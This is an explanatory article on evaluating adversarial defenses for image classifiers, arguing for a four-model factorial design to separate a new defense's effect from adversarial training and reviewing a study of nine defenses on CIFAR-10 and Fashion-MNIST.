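# Comparing adversarial defenses with and without adversarial training

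## Adversarial examples, defenses and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, though a person would notice little or no change. The best-known cases are images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) showed that adding an imperceptibly small pattern to a photograph changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave it. Researchers have proposed many defenses since then, and most have failed under closer testing. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples made against that same model, is one of the few that have lasted. Researchers who propose a new defense often combine it with adversarial training and publish one score for the combination, so it is unclear how much the new defense contributed.

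CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a 32-by-32-pixel color picture from one of ten categories, such as frogs or trucks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. The network labeled 95.2% of unmodified images correctly. This percentage is its clean accuracy, which doesn't measure how well it labels images that someone has tampered with.

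### What the attacker may do

To measure a defense, researchers first have to fix a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, break down into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal here is simple: any wrong label counts as a success. (A targeted attack, which has to produce one particular wrong label, is harder.)

The attacker's capability is a perturbation budget, usually "ℓ∞ 8/255" for CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The ℓ∞ norm of a change to the image is the largest change to any single number, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every number up or down by as much as 8 levels. For example, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Papers usually rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1, so they divide the 8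 by 255, and some write the result as 0.031.

The perturbation budget should be small enough that an image's correct label does not change, and it mostly is. But *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates, from a small study with human subjects, that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label, and people score only around 90% on them. A perfect score at 8/255 is therefore not a sensible target. Real attackers also do not confine themselves to an ℓ∞ budget. Carlini and colleagues still defend the convention, arguing that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats.

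Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. The gradient used here shows how the model's loss (a measure of how badly it does on the correct label) would change if each pixel value increased slightly. The fast gradient sign method, introduced in the 2014 paper, uses the gradient once, changing every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves any value that has gone outside the budget back to its edge.

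A black-box attacker does not have the model's weights. Some black-box attacks only query the model and study its outputs, while others train a substitute model. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) describes an adaptive version of the substitute attack, in which the attacker takes part of the training data, replaces its labels with the defended model's predictions, and trains a new network on the result. The attacker then runs white-box attacks on the substitute to produce images that may also fool the original model.

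An attack is adaptive when the attacker designs it for the specific defense being tested. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) require that the attack be designed after the defense is complete, exploit everything known about the defense, and be limited only by the threat model. Designing an attack for a specific defense does not guarantee that the attack is good, though. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defenses they selected, even though almost all of these already came with an adaptive evaluation by their inventors.

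### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under attack. The exact definition is more demanding than that sounds. For a classifier $f$, test images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and a budget $\varepsilon$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\,\big]$$

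An image counts toward a model's robust accuracy only if no permitted change makes the model misclassify it. Nobody can check every change, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended models, that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images that survive it. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was poor, so the measured accuracy can be too high but not too low.

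The measured robustness of the network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially depended on the attack. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the one-step gradient attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) later introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning and counts the model as failing on an image if any of the four succeeds. For a model from Mądry's group with a published robust accuracy of 47.04%, AutoAttack found 44.04%. Across 49 models from the recent literature, it lowered the published figure for all but one, and for 13 by more than ten points. One model dropped from 66.9% to 26.93%. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack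 Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) improved on the best known evaluation for 29 of 45 top defenses on RobustBench.

Comparing two models does not cancel these errors. Each score is an upper bound, so the difference between two scores can be larger or smaller than the true difference. If the attack works well on the plain model and badly on the defended one, the defense will seem to have helped even if it has not.

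Some papers instead report attack success rate, which is easy to confuse with robust accuracy. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) defines success rate over only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack, and robust accuracy over the whole test set. For a network with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy, the attack success rate is therefore about 47.5%, not 54.2% (100% minus the robust accuracy).

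### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst permitted version of each image. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the perturbation, $L$ the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the data. The inner maximization is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimization is training.

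In a single training step on CIFAR-10, the program takes a batch of images and adds a random perturbation within the budget to each. Then, seven times, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel value by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any total change larger than 8 levels. Next, it computes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them to lower the loss on the perturbed images, which keep their correct labels. Because this changes the network, the program has to build new perturbations against the updated weights for the next batch. Each of the seven attack steps needs a forward and backward pass through the network, as does the weight update, so one update takes roughly eight times as much computation as an ordinary one.

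Adversarial training treats the perturbed images as fixed while it updates the weights, even though changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this simplification for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

The strength of the attack used in training matters a great deal. A network trained with the one-step attack at a large perturbation budget overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that this attack produces, and it had no robustness against PGD.

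Adversarial training with PGD greatly improves robust accuracy. Ordinary classifiers have essentially none at 8/255, and *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) lists two at 0.0%. PGD training raised robust accuracy to 45.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. Both figures have improved since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy for the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at this perturbation budget. Across RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models at this budget, however, clean accuracy is still on average 7.6 points below that of an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar architecture.

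### Retraining is something else

Many defenses require retraining the network for reasons unrelated to attacks. If a defense distorts every image before classification, a network trained only on undistorted images will do badly on harmless ones, and its owner has to retrain it on distorted images to recover accuracy. A defense that changes the network's architecture also requires retraining. Mahmood and colleagues call this network retraining and clearly distinguish it from adversarial training. Network retraining doesn't involve searching for image changes that raise the loss, as adversarial training does.

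The phrase "adversarial retraining" is ambiguous. Athalye and colleagues use it to mean adversarial training, but a reader could easily take it to mean any retraining that an adversarial defense needs. If a paper describes an attack inside the training loop, the model has had adversarial training, whatever the method is called.

### What other defenses change

Defenses other than adversarial training can be grouped by the part of the system they act on. The largest group modifies the input. Feature Distillation compresses each image with a modified version of JPEG intended to remove the adversarial noise. Barrage of Random Transforms randomly selects operations from ten groups, including swirling, added noise and conversion to grayscale, and applies them in random order, so the attacker cannot know in advance which version of the image the classifier will receive.

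Some defenses change the network's architecture. k-Winners-Take-All replaces the activation function, which determines what each unit in a layer passes on, with one that keeps the k largest values in the layer and sets the rest to zero. Ensemble defenses combine several models. One of them, ADP, trains several networks together and encourages their predictions for the wrong labels to differ, in the hope that an image that fools one network will not fool the others.

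Detectors try to recognize an attacked image and refuse to label it. The Odds are Odd makes many noisy copies of an input and tests whether the network's class scores shift as they do for harmless images. Finally, some defenses do extra computation on every image at test time. Croce, Gowal and colleagues divide these into methods that "purify" the input by optimizing it and methods that adjust the model. The nine defenses they examined took between 2 and 518 times as long to classify an image as the underlying model.

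A defense can belong to several of these groups. Buffer Zones gives each of several classifiers its own secret image transformation and returns a label only when all the classifiers agree, so it is an input defense, an ensemble and a detector.

### Gradient masking

A defense can also score well through gradient masking, which makes the attacker's gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. Croce and Hein give an unusually clear example in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues with 81.30% clean accuracy. A PGD-type attack using the standard loss only reduced accuracy to 79.67%. The network's confidence was so high that the computed gradient rounded to zero for nearly every pixel, leaving the attack almost no gradient to use. Dividing all the network's output scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any of its decisions. An attack using a loss that does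 not depend on the scale of the scores reduced accuracy to 41.16%.

Masking is common: Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defenses accepted at one 2018 conference relied on it. They also listed signs that give it away:

- one-step attacks do better than iterative ones
- black-box attacks do better than white-box ones
- random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss
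- attacks with an unlimited budget still fail on some images
- a larger budget does not bring more success

The absence of these signs is weak evidence against gradient masking, since Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defense can pass all five checks even when its score is due to masking. The second sign also explains why black-box tests are worth running. A white-box attacker can in principle do anything a black-box attacker can, but "white-box attack" usually means a gradient attack, and where the gradients are useless, an attack that doesn't use them may do more damage.

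### One score for two defenses

Adversarial training changes the images that a network learns from but not the input pipeline, the architecture or the number of models, so it can be combined with almost any of the defenses above. Mahmood and colleagues cite this in explaining why they left it out of their tests of nine defenses. Tramèr and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which papers combine their defense with adversarial training and claim that the pair is stronger than either alone.

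The practice continues in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compares its add-on module, A3, with seven earlier ones, each on top of adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training reaches 44.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, and adding A3 raises this to 47.28%. The module therefore adds three percentage points to a network that was already robust, but these figures don't show what it would do for an ordinarily trained network. Measuring the effect of each defense with and without the other requires four models: one with neither defense, one with only A3, one with only adversarial training, and one with both.

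## Four models that separate a defense from adversarial training

The table below gives a symbol for each model's robust accuracy, in percent. All four accuracies must be measured on the same test images and with the same perturbation budget.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new defense | $R_0$ | $R_A$ |
| With the new defense | $R_D$ | $R_{DA}$ |

Medical researchers call this layout a two-by-two factorial trial: each patient gets one treatment, the other, both or neither. Kahan, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands for factorial trials*, point out that "the effect" of one treatment has no definite meaning in such a trial, because the treatment may work differently in patients who also take the other. "The effect of the defense" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean the stand-alone gain, measured on an ordinarily trained network, or the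 added gain, measured on top of adversarial training:

$$\text{stand-alone gain}=R_D-R_0 \qquad\qquad \text{added gain}=R_{DA}-R_A$$

The interaction is the difference between the two:

$$I=(R_{DA}-R_A)-(R_D-R_0)=R_{DA}-R_D-R_A+R_0$$

The interaction is zero if the defense helps equally with and without adversarial training, positive if it helps more with adversarial training, and negative if it helps less. Regrouping the same four terms as $(R_{DA}-R_D)-(R_A-R_0)$ shows that the interaction is also the change in the gain from adversarial training when the new defense is present. The formula therefore gives no reason to attribute the interaction to one method rather than the other.

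Rearranging gives the total improvement of the stacked model over the undefended one:

$$R_{DA}-R_0=(R_D-R_0)+(R_A-R_0)+I$$

A paper that reports only $R_{DA}$ leaves all three terms on the right unknown. Suppose the undefended network scores 0 and the network with both the defense and adversarial training scores 50. Adversarial training may account for the whole gain (0 + 50 + 0), the two methods' gains may add up (20 + 30 + 0), or they may largely overlap (20 + 50 − 20).

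Reporting $R_A$ as well lets readers calculate how much the defense adds to adversarial training, but not how much it helps alone or how the two interact. The A3 module, for example, added three points to an adversarially trained network. If an ordinary network scores zero at the same budget with or without A3, the interaction is +3 points. If A3 raises the ordinary network from zero to 10%, the interaction is −7 points.

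### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. An undefended network scores 0 and adversarial training alone scores 50. Two new defenses, X and Y, give these results:

| | Alone | Stacked | Stand-alone gain | Added gain | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense X | 20 | 48 | +20 | −2 | −22 |
| Defense Y | 5 | 56 | +5 | +6 | +1 |

X scores 15 points higher than Y on an ordinary network but 8 points lower on an adversarially trained one, and both rankings are correct. X's score with adversarial training also looks respectable by itself, although adding X made the adversarially trained network slightly worse.

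Now suppose that one paper reports a score of 48 for X stacked and another reports a score of 5 for Y alone. Of the 43-point difference, 28 points come from adding adversarial training to X, and only 15 reflect X's advantage over Y on an ordinary network.

Averaging a defense's gains with and without adversarial training does not help either. Factorial trials often do the equivalent by pooling patients who did and didn't receive the other treatment, and Kahan and colleagues warn that this can be biased when the treatments interact. X's average gain is 9 points and Y's is 5.5, so X looks better overall, but adding X to a network either gains 20 points or loses 2, depending on whether the network is adversarially trained.

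In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) call a change of direction like X's a qualitative or crossover interaction. One of their examples is a breast cancer trial in which young patients with low progesterone receptor levels did better without the drug tamoxifen, while all other groups did better with it. Treating everyone may still be sensible when a treatment helps everyone to different degrees, but it isn't when there is a crossover.

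### Confounding and effect modification

Mahmood and colleagues left adversarial training out of their tests partly because including it would be "essentially adding in confounding variables". "Confounding" here refers to two different problems.

A confounder is something that differs between the groups being compared and also affects the outcome. Adversarial training is a confounder when defense X uses it and defense Y does not. Using it with both defenses or with neither removes the confounder.

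If every defense in a study has the same adversarial training, the comparison is not confounded. The stacked scores of 48 and 56 fairly show which defense works better with adversarial training, but not which works better without it, because adversarial training may change what each defense does. Epidemiologists call this effect modification. *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, from the European Union's food safety agency (EFSA), describes it as "entirely different from confounding". In its example, an exposure triples the rate of an outcome in men but raises it by 50% in women. Both figures can be right, but it would be a mistake to apply either one to the other sex.

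So confounding is a reason to treat all defenses alike, but not by itself a reason to leave adversarial training out. Mahmood and colleagues also give a better reason to omit it: they wanted to know how much each defense improves security on its own. Measuring that requires models without adversarial training.

Confounding can also affect the estimate of the interaction. Suppose a researcher tests a defense on her own ordinary network and on a downloaded adversarially trained model that is larger and has seen more images. Each gain is valid for the network she measured it on, but the difference between the gains may be due to the size or the extra data. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of a drug whose effect varies with hair color. Hair color may only be correlated with a gene that changes the drug's effect, in which case dyeing a patient's hair would make no difference. To attribute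 an interaction to adversarial training, the two base models should differ only in whether they were adversarially trained.

### When one of the four models is missing

Carlini and colleagues recommend ablation studies, which remove parts of a defense and test what is left. They also ask anyone who combines several techniques to argue why these "combine usefully". Usually, the researcher starts with the complete system and removes one part at a time. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, describe this for a network with adversarial training, random image cropping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They train the full version, then three more versions, each missing one of these.

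With only two components, this procedure produces $R_{DA}$, $R_A$ and $R_D$, but not $R_0$, the score of the undefended network. That may matter little against a strong white-box attack, where an undefended network scores close to zero. Against a black-box attack, the undefended score can vary widely, and Mahmood and colleagues discuss cases from 40% to 99%. Without $R_0$, readers can't tell whether a defense that scores 45% alone raised the score by 5 points or by 45.

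The separate effects of X and adversarial training also may not add up to their combined effect. Removing X from the stacked model raises the score by 2 points, and removing adversarial training lowers it by 28. These "contributions" of −2 and +28 add up to 26, although the stacked model scores 48 points higher than the undefended one. Adding each ingredient separately to the undefended network instead gives gains of 20 and 50, which add up to 70. Removal counts the interaction twice and addition leaves it out, so neither pair of numbers adds up to the total unless the interaction is zero.

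Drug regulators have the same problem when a company tests two new cancer drugs together. *Development of Cancer Drugs for Use in Novel Combination* (2025), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), highly recommends a factorial trial where feasible. The classic version has four arms: the combination, each drug alone, and standard care. Three arms may be enough when there is evidence that one drug does nothing by itself, and companies can sometimes use outside data in place of a missing arm. But the FDA considers summary results from published studies generally good only for suggesting hypotheses. Taking a missing $R_D$ from another paper calls for at least as much caution, since that paper may have used a different network, budget or attack.

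Training all four models mainly requires more computation. The two that papers on stacked defenses tend to omit, those without adversarial training, need the least. Suppose adversarial training takes eight times as much computation as ordinary training and the new defense adds little. The two adversarially trained models then take about 16 units of computation, and the two ordinary ones take about 2. A researcher who already has $R_A$ and $R_{DA}$ can therefore complete the table with about an eighth more training computation.

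### Percentage points or remaining errors

The gains so far are in percentage points. A gain can also be expressed as the share of remaining errors that the defense removes:

$$\frac{R_D-R_0}{100-R_0}\ \text{ alone,}\qquad\qquad \frac{R_{DA}-R_A}{100-R_A}\ \text{ stacked}$$

The choice between measuring gains in points and measuring the share of errors removed can change the conclusion. Defense Y gains 5 points alone and 6 stacked, which looks like almost no interaction. But it removes 5% of errors alone and 12% stacked, because adversarial training has already halved the number of errors. A third invented defense, Z, scores 20 alone and 60 stacked. Adversarial training halves Z's gain from 20 points to 10 but makes no difference to the share of remaining errors it removes, which is 20% both times.

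Pharmacologists call the error-based standard Bliss independence. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* states that the fraction a combination leaves unaffected should equal the product of the fractions each drug leaves unaffected on its own. For Z, that is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40% errors. *Analysis of drug combinations* compares this standard with simple addition for two drugs that each produce 25% of an effect. Addition predicts 50% for the pair, while Bliss independence predicts just under 44%. If the pair produced 47%, it would fall short of the prediction from addition but exceed the one from Bliss independence.

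Even the sign of an interaction can depend on the scale. In data that VanderWeele and Knol use, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.67% with asbestos only, 0.95% with smoking only, and 4.5% with both. In percentage points, the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by almost 3 points. But smoking alone multiplied the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1. If these effects multiplied, both together would raise the risk 53-fold, but they raised it only 41-fold. VanderWeele and Knol also note that if two factors each affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of these scales. Saying that a defense "interacts with adversarial training" therefore means little without specifying the scale.

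Crossovers are the exception because they hold on both scales. X helps an ordinary network and harms an adversarially trained one. The ranking of X and Y also reverses between these settings on either scale, because both scales rank the higher score first within each setting.

For practical decisions, percentage points are usually better. VanderWeele and Knol imagine having 100 doses of a drug that raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio is larger in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but the doses would cure five extra people in the second group and only three in the first. Someone running an image classifier similarly cares how many more attacked images it classifies correctly. The error scale is more useful for judging whether two defenses work independently. A paper should print all four scores, not just the gains, so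 that readers can calculate both the percentage-point and error-scale comparisons.

Neither scale shows what causes the interaction. Suppose the 20 images in every 100 that X protects are easy ones, all among the 50 that adversarial training protects. If neither defense interfered with the other, the stacked model would score 50 and the interaction would be −20. Overlap could therefore account for all but two points of X's interaction of −22. Comparing the models image by image would show how much of the interaction comes from overlap.

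### Clean accuracy sets the ceiling

An attacker can leave an image unchanged, so any image that the model gets wrong without an attack also counts as an error under attack. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed clean accuracy, as long as both scores cover the whole test set and the model has to label every image. With a detector, robust accuracy can be higher if researchers count a rejected attack as a success, because the detector may reject attacked images that the model would have mislabeled.

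The ceiling can force an interaction to be negative. Suppose an adversarially trained network has 85% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy. A defense that doesn't change clean accuracy can raise robust accuracy by at most 35 points. If the same defense adds 60 points on an ordinary network, the interaction is at best −25 points, however well the two work together. Mahmood and colleagues account for this limited room for improvement when they judge stand-alone gains. They consider that a 10-point gain may be good if the undefended network already classifies 85% of attacked images correctly, but they want at least 25 points if it classifies 40% correctly.

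Each of the four models' accuracy under attack is also limited by its accuracy on clean images. If X lowers the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained network from 85% to 52%, its stacked score of 48% is close to the maximum of 52%. The defense would then be resisting attacks quite well and losing accuracy mainly on clean images, which retraining might fix.

Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy does not solve this. Gupta and Passerone list this ratio, called the retention rate, for images with corruptions such as noise or blur. For attacked images, the ratio would be 59% (50/85) for the base network and 92% (48/52) for the network with X, even though X lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Reporting clean accuracy beside each of the four scores is safer.

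### Different readers need different comparisons

Carlini and colleagues note that how researchers evaluate a defense should depend on why they are studying it. Someone designing a new defense usually wants to know whether it works at all, and the stand-alone gain measures that most directly. In a stacked model, adversarial training can keep the score high even if the new component does nothing. A designer who intends the component only as a supplement to adversarial training needs to measure the added gain instead. The FDA accepts a similar rationale for a drug that does little alone but is expected to strengthen another.

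Someone deploying a classifier has to choose between complete systems. Kahan and colleagues suggest that when the other treatment is already in common use, the question should take it into account. If a company already uses adversarial training, it should look at the gain from adding the defense, which favors Y and rules out X. If it can't afford adversarial training, or can't accept the loss of clean accuracy, it should look at $R_D$, which favors X. Carlini and colleagues point out that where attacks are very unlikely and mistakes under attack do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be too much. The undefended network could then be the best choice.

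A company that wants to install one defense across many existing models needs a weighted average, which corresponds to what Kahan and colleagues call the effect under usual practice. If a fraction $p$ of the models has had adversarial training, X gains $20-22p$ points on average and Y gains $5+p$, so X gains more when fewer than about 65% of the models are adversarially trained. Installing X on the models without adversarial training and Y on the others would be better still.

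The added gain does not show whether the defense was worth the extra computation. *Analysis of drug combinations* simulates two drugs with identical effects, where a dose of 4 of either one produces 25% of the effect and a dose of 8 produces 91%. Combining 4 of each could exceed both the additive and the Bliss predictions and still do much worse than 8 of one. A deployer can check for this by spending the defense's extra computation on a larger adversarially trained network instead and seeing whether that gains more.

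A scientist who wants to know how two defenses affect each other needs the interaction, which takes all four models to compute. The interaction is also the figure most exposed to bad measurements, because an error in any one score changes it by the same amount. Suppose X's stand-alone score of 20 was due to gradient masking, and a better attack reduces it to 0. The interaction then shrinks from −22 to −2, so most of the apparent conflict between X and adversarial training came from a weak attack on one of the four models. Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, ask researchers to state whether each effect applies in the presence or absence of the other treatment, and how they tested for an interaction. Researchers who have trained all four models could follow both rules in papers on adversarial defenses without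 running any more experiments.

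## Testing each defense without adversarial training

In a 2021 *Entropy* study, Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defenses to measure how much each one improves security on its own. They argued that adding a second technique makes it harder to tell where a defense's security comes from, so they trained no model adversarially and retrained a network only when the defense required it.

### Nine defenses under the same attacks

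Six of the nine are defenses described earlier: Feature Distillation, Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), ADP, The Odds are Odd (Odds) and Buffer Zones (BUZz). The other three work as follows:

- ComDefend compresses each image with one neural network, adds noise, and rebuilds the image with a second network before classifying it.
- The Distribution Classifier (DistC) makes many randomly resized and padded copies of an image, classifies all of them, and lets a second classifier decide from the spread of the results.
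- Error Correcting Output Codes (ECOC) gives each class a string of bits, which an ensemble of networks has to predict. The strings for any two classes differ in many places, so an attacker has to flip several bits to change the label.

The researchers tested all nine defenses on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grayscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten categories. Wherever they could, they built the defenses on the same network for each dataset, ResNet56 for CIFAR-10 and VGG16 for Fashion-MNIST. Without a defense, ResNet56 labeled 92.8% of clean images correctly and VGG16 labeled 93.6% correctly.

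All the attacks in this study are substitute attacks. In the weaker "pure" attack, the attacker trains the substitute on the original training images and labels, so the attack is the same whatever the defense. In the adaptive attack, the attacker has 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images and trains the substitute on the defended model's labels for them. The attacker then makes a copy of every image, shifted in a direction chosen using the substitute's gradients, has the defended model label the copies, and retrains the substitute. Mahmood and colleagues ran four such rounds, each doubling the number of images.

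They then attacked the finished substitute with six gradient methods, each in a targeted and an untargeted form, and tested the defense on the resulting images. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.05 on CIFAR-10, or about 13/255 instead of the usual 8/255, and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST. The scores are therefore not comparable with RobustBench scores, which come from white-box attacks with a smaller budget.

The study's metric is

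$$A_i = D_i - V$$

where $D_i$ is the accuracy of the $i$-th defense under a given attack and $V$ is the accuracy of the undefended ("vanilla") network under the same attack. This is the stand-alone gain, $R_D-R_0$, for a black-box attacker. The researchers add that they don't aim to show that any defense is broken.

### Most of the gains were small

The most damaging attack on the undefended networks was the untargeted momentum iterative method (MIM), a relative of PGD in which each step carries over part of the direction of the steps before it. When the attacker held all the training images, MIM left the undefended network with 25.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11.1% on Fashion-MNIST. The nine defenses changed these scores by the following numbers of percentage points:

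| Defense | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| BUZz with eight networks (BUZz-8) | +66.7 | +80.9 |
| Odds | +31.9 | +2.4 |
| BaRT (best version on each dataset) | +18.4 | +30.6 |
| Feature Distillation | +13.8 | −4.3 |
| ComDefend | +8.4 | +7.4 |
| DistC | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| ECOC | −3.0 | +7.4 |
| ADP | −11.2 | −0.7 |
| k-WTA | −12.4 | −4.8 |

Mahmood and colleagues call a gain of less than 25 points marginal. By that standard, seven of the nine defenses were marginal on each dataset. The exceptions were BUZz on both datasets, Odds on CIFAR-10 and BaRT on Fashion-MNIST.

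Four defenses (DistC, ECOC, ADP and k-WTA) did worse on CIFAR-10 than no defense. Each score is based on about 1,000 attacked images, so chance alone can move a gain by three or four points. The losses of DistC and ECOC may therefore be due to chance, but the losses of ADP and k-WTA are too large for that. The researchers say they have no adequate explanation for ADP's loss. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher than the undefended network's.

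The gains also depend heavily on how much of the training data the attacker has. With only 1% of the training images, an attacker using MIM left the undefended CIFAR-10 network at 79.3% accuracy, and BUZz-8 gained 20.0 points. With all of the images, BUZz-8 gained 66.7 points, because the undefended network's accuracy fell much further than BUZz-8's, which dropped from 99.3% to 92.6%. BUZz-8 removed 97% of the undefended network's errors against the weaker attacker and 90% against the stronger one. Against the attacker with 1% of the images, none of the nine defenses gained 25 points on CIFAR-10 under any attack.

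$D_i$ is 100% minus the attack success rate, not robust accuracy over the whole test set. Under one untargeted attack, the undefended CIFAR-10 network had a $D_i$ of 98.6%, although it labels only 92.8% of clean images correctly. That is possible only if the researchers attacked images that the network already classified correctly. Their set-up follows *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification* by Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), which introduced BUZz and selects images this way.

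The BUZz paper converts one into the other by multiplying by clean accuracy, counting every harmless image that a defense rejects as an error. Because BUZz-8 and Odds both lose clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, the conversion shrinks their gains, from 66.7 points to about 46 for BUZz-8 and from 31.9 to about 17 for Odds. By this measure, Odds is marginal too, and BUZz is the only one of the nine defenses with a large gain on CIFAR-10.

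### Problems with the design

The researchers could have tested an adversarially trained network, with nothing added to it, as a tenth defense without introducing confounding. This would have taken only one extra network per dataset, and each gain would still have come from a single defense. Because they didn't include such a network, their results can't show whether any of the nine defenses beats adversarial training.

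The BUZz paper did compare its defense with an adversarially retrained network. On CIFAR-10, Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues found that the best black-box attack succeeded on 55% of images against that network and on only 7% against BUZz-8. But they retrained the network on adversarial examples made against five other networks, while PGD training uses examples made against the network being trained. The comparison with PGD training, the stronger and better-known method, is still to be done.

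Although no network in the nine-defense study was trained on adversarial examples, two of the defenses used them to choose settings. To set the threshold at which Odds flags an image as suspicious, Mahmood and colleagues ran a white-box PGD attack on the undefended network and produced 50,000 adversarial images for CIFAR-10 and 60,000 for Fashion-MNIST. For Feature Distillation, they tried 100 combinations of two compression settings on each dataset and compared them partly by accuracy on 500 adversarial images.

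Neither procedure is adversarial training, because neither changes the classifier's weights. But both give the defense information about attacks that k-WTA, for example, never received. The adversarial images can't be removed from Odds, because they are part of the original method. The study excluded techniques beyond what the original defense focuses on, and that rule allows these images. The rule is reasonable, but under it "without adversarial training" is not the same as "without adversarial examples", so a paper should specify which condition it used.

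**The winner is a bundle.** BUZz is itself a combination of secret transformations, several networks and a unanimous vote, and the figure of 66.7 points belongs to all three together. The BUZz paper has some results for CIFAR-10 that help to take it apart:

| System | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One network with a secret transformation | 56% | 90% |
| Two networks of different architectures, no transformations | 37% | 86% |
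| BUZz with two networks | 32% | 85% |
| BUZz with four networks | 14% | 81% |
| One ordinary network that rejects images below 99% confidence | 11% | 79% |
| BUZz with eight networks | 7% | 76% |

Surprisingly, the single ordinary network in the fifth row, with no transformations or voting, came close to BUZz-8 just by rejecting any image it classified with less than 99% confidence. Much of BUZz's gain on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from its ability to reject images. Odds, the only other one of the nine defenses that can do this, is also the only other one to pass 25 points on CIFAR-10.

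A confidence threshold is probably not a good defense, though. Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attacker could aim for confident mistakes, which the attacks in these tests did not do. The threshold also gave only limited security on Fashion-MNIST.

**The attack may be weak against detectors.** When a defense rejects one of the attacker's queries, Mahmood and colleagues leave that image out of the substitute's training data, because the substitute has no label for "rejected". A defense that rejects many queries therefore gives the attacker less data to train on. The researchers count this as an advantage of detectors, but say it is an open question whether an attack that used the rejected images would do better.

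On Fashion-MNIST, the adaptive attack did better than the pure one against almost every defense, but not against BUZz-8. An attacker who can query a defense should do at least as well as one who can't, so the score for BUZz-8 may be too high. Tramèr and colleagues had already circumvented four of the other defenses, Odds, ECOC, ADP and k-WTA, with white-box attacks.

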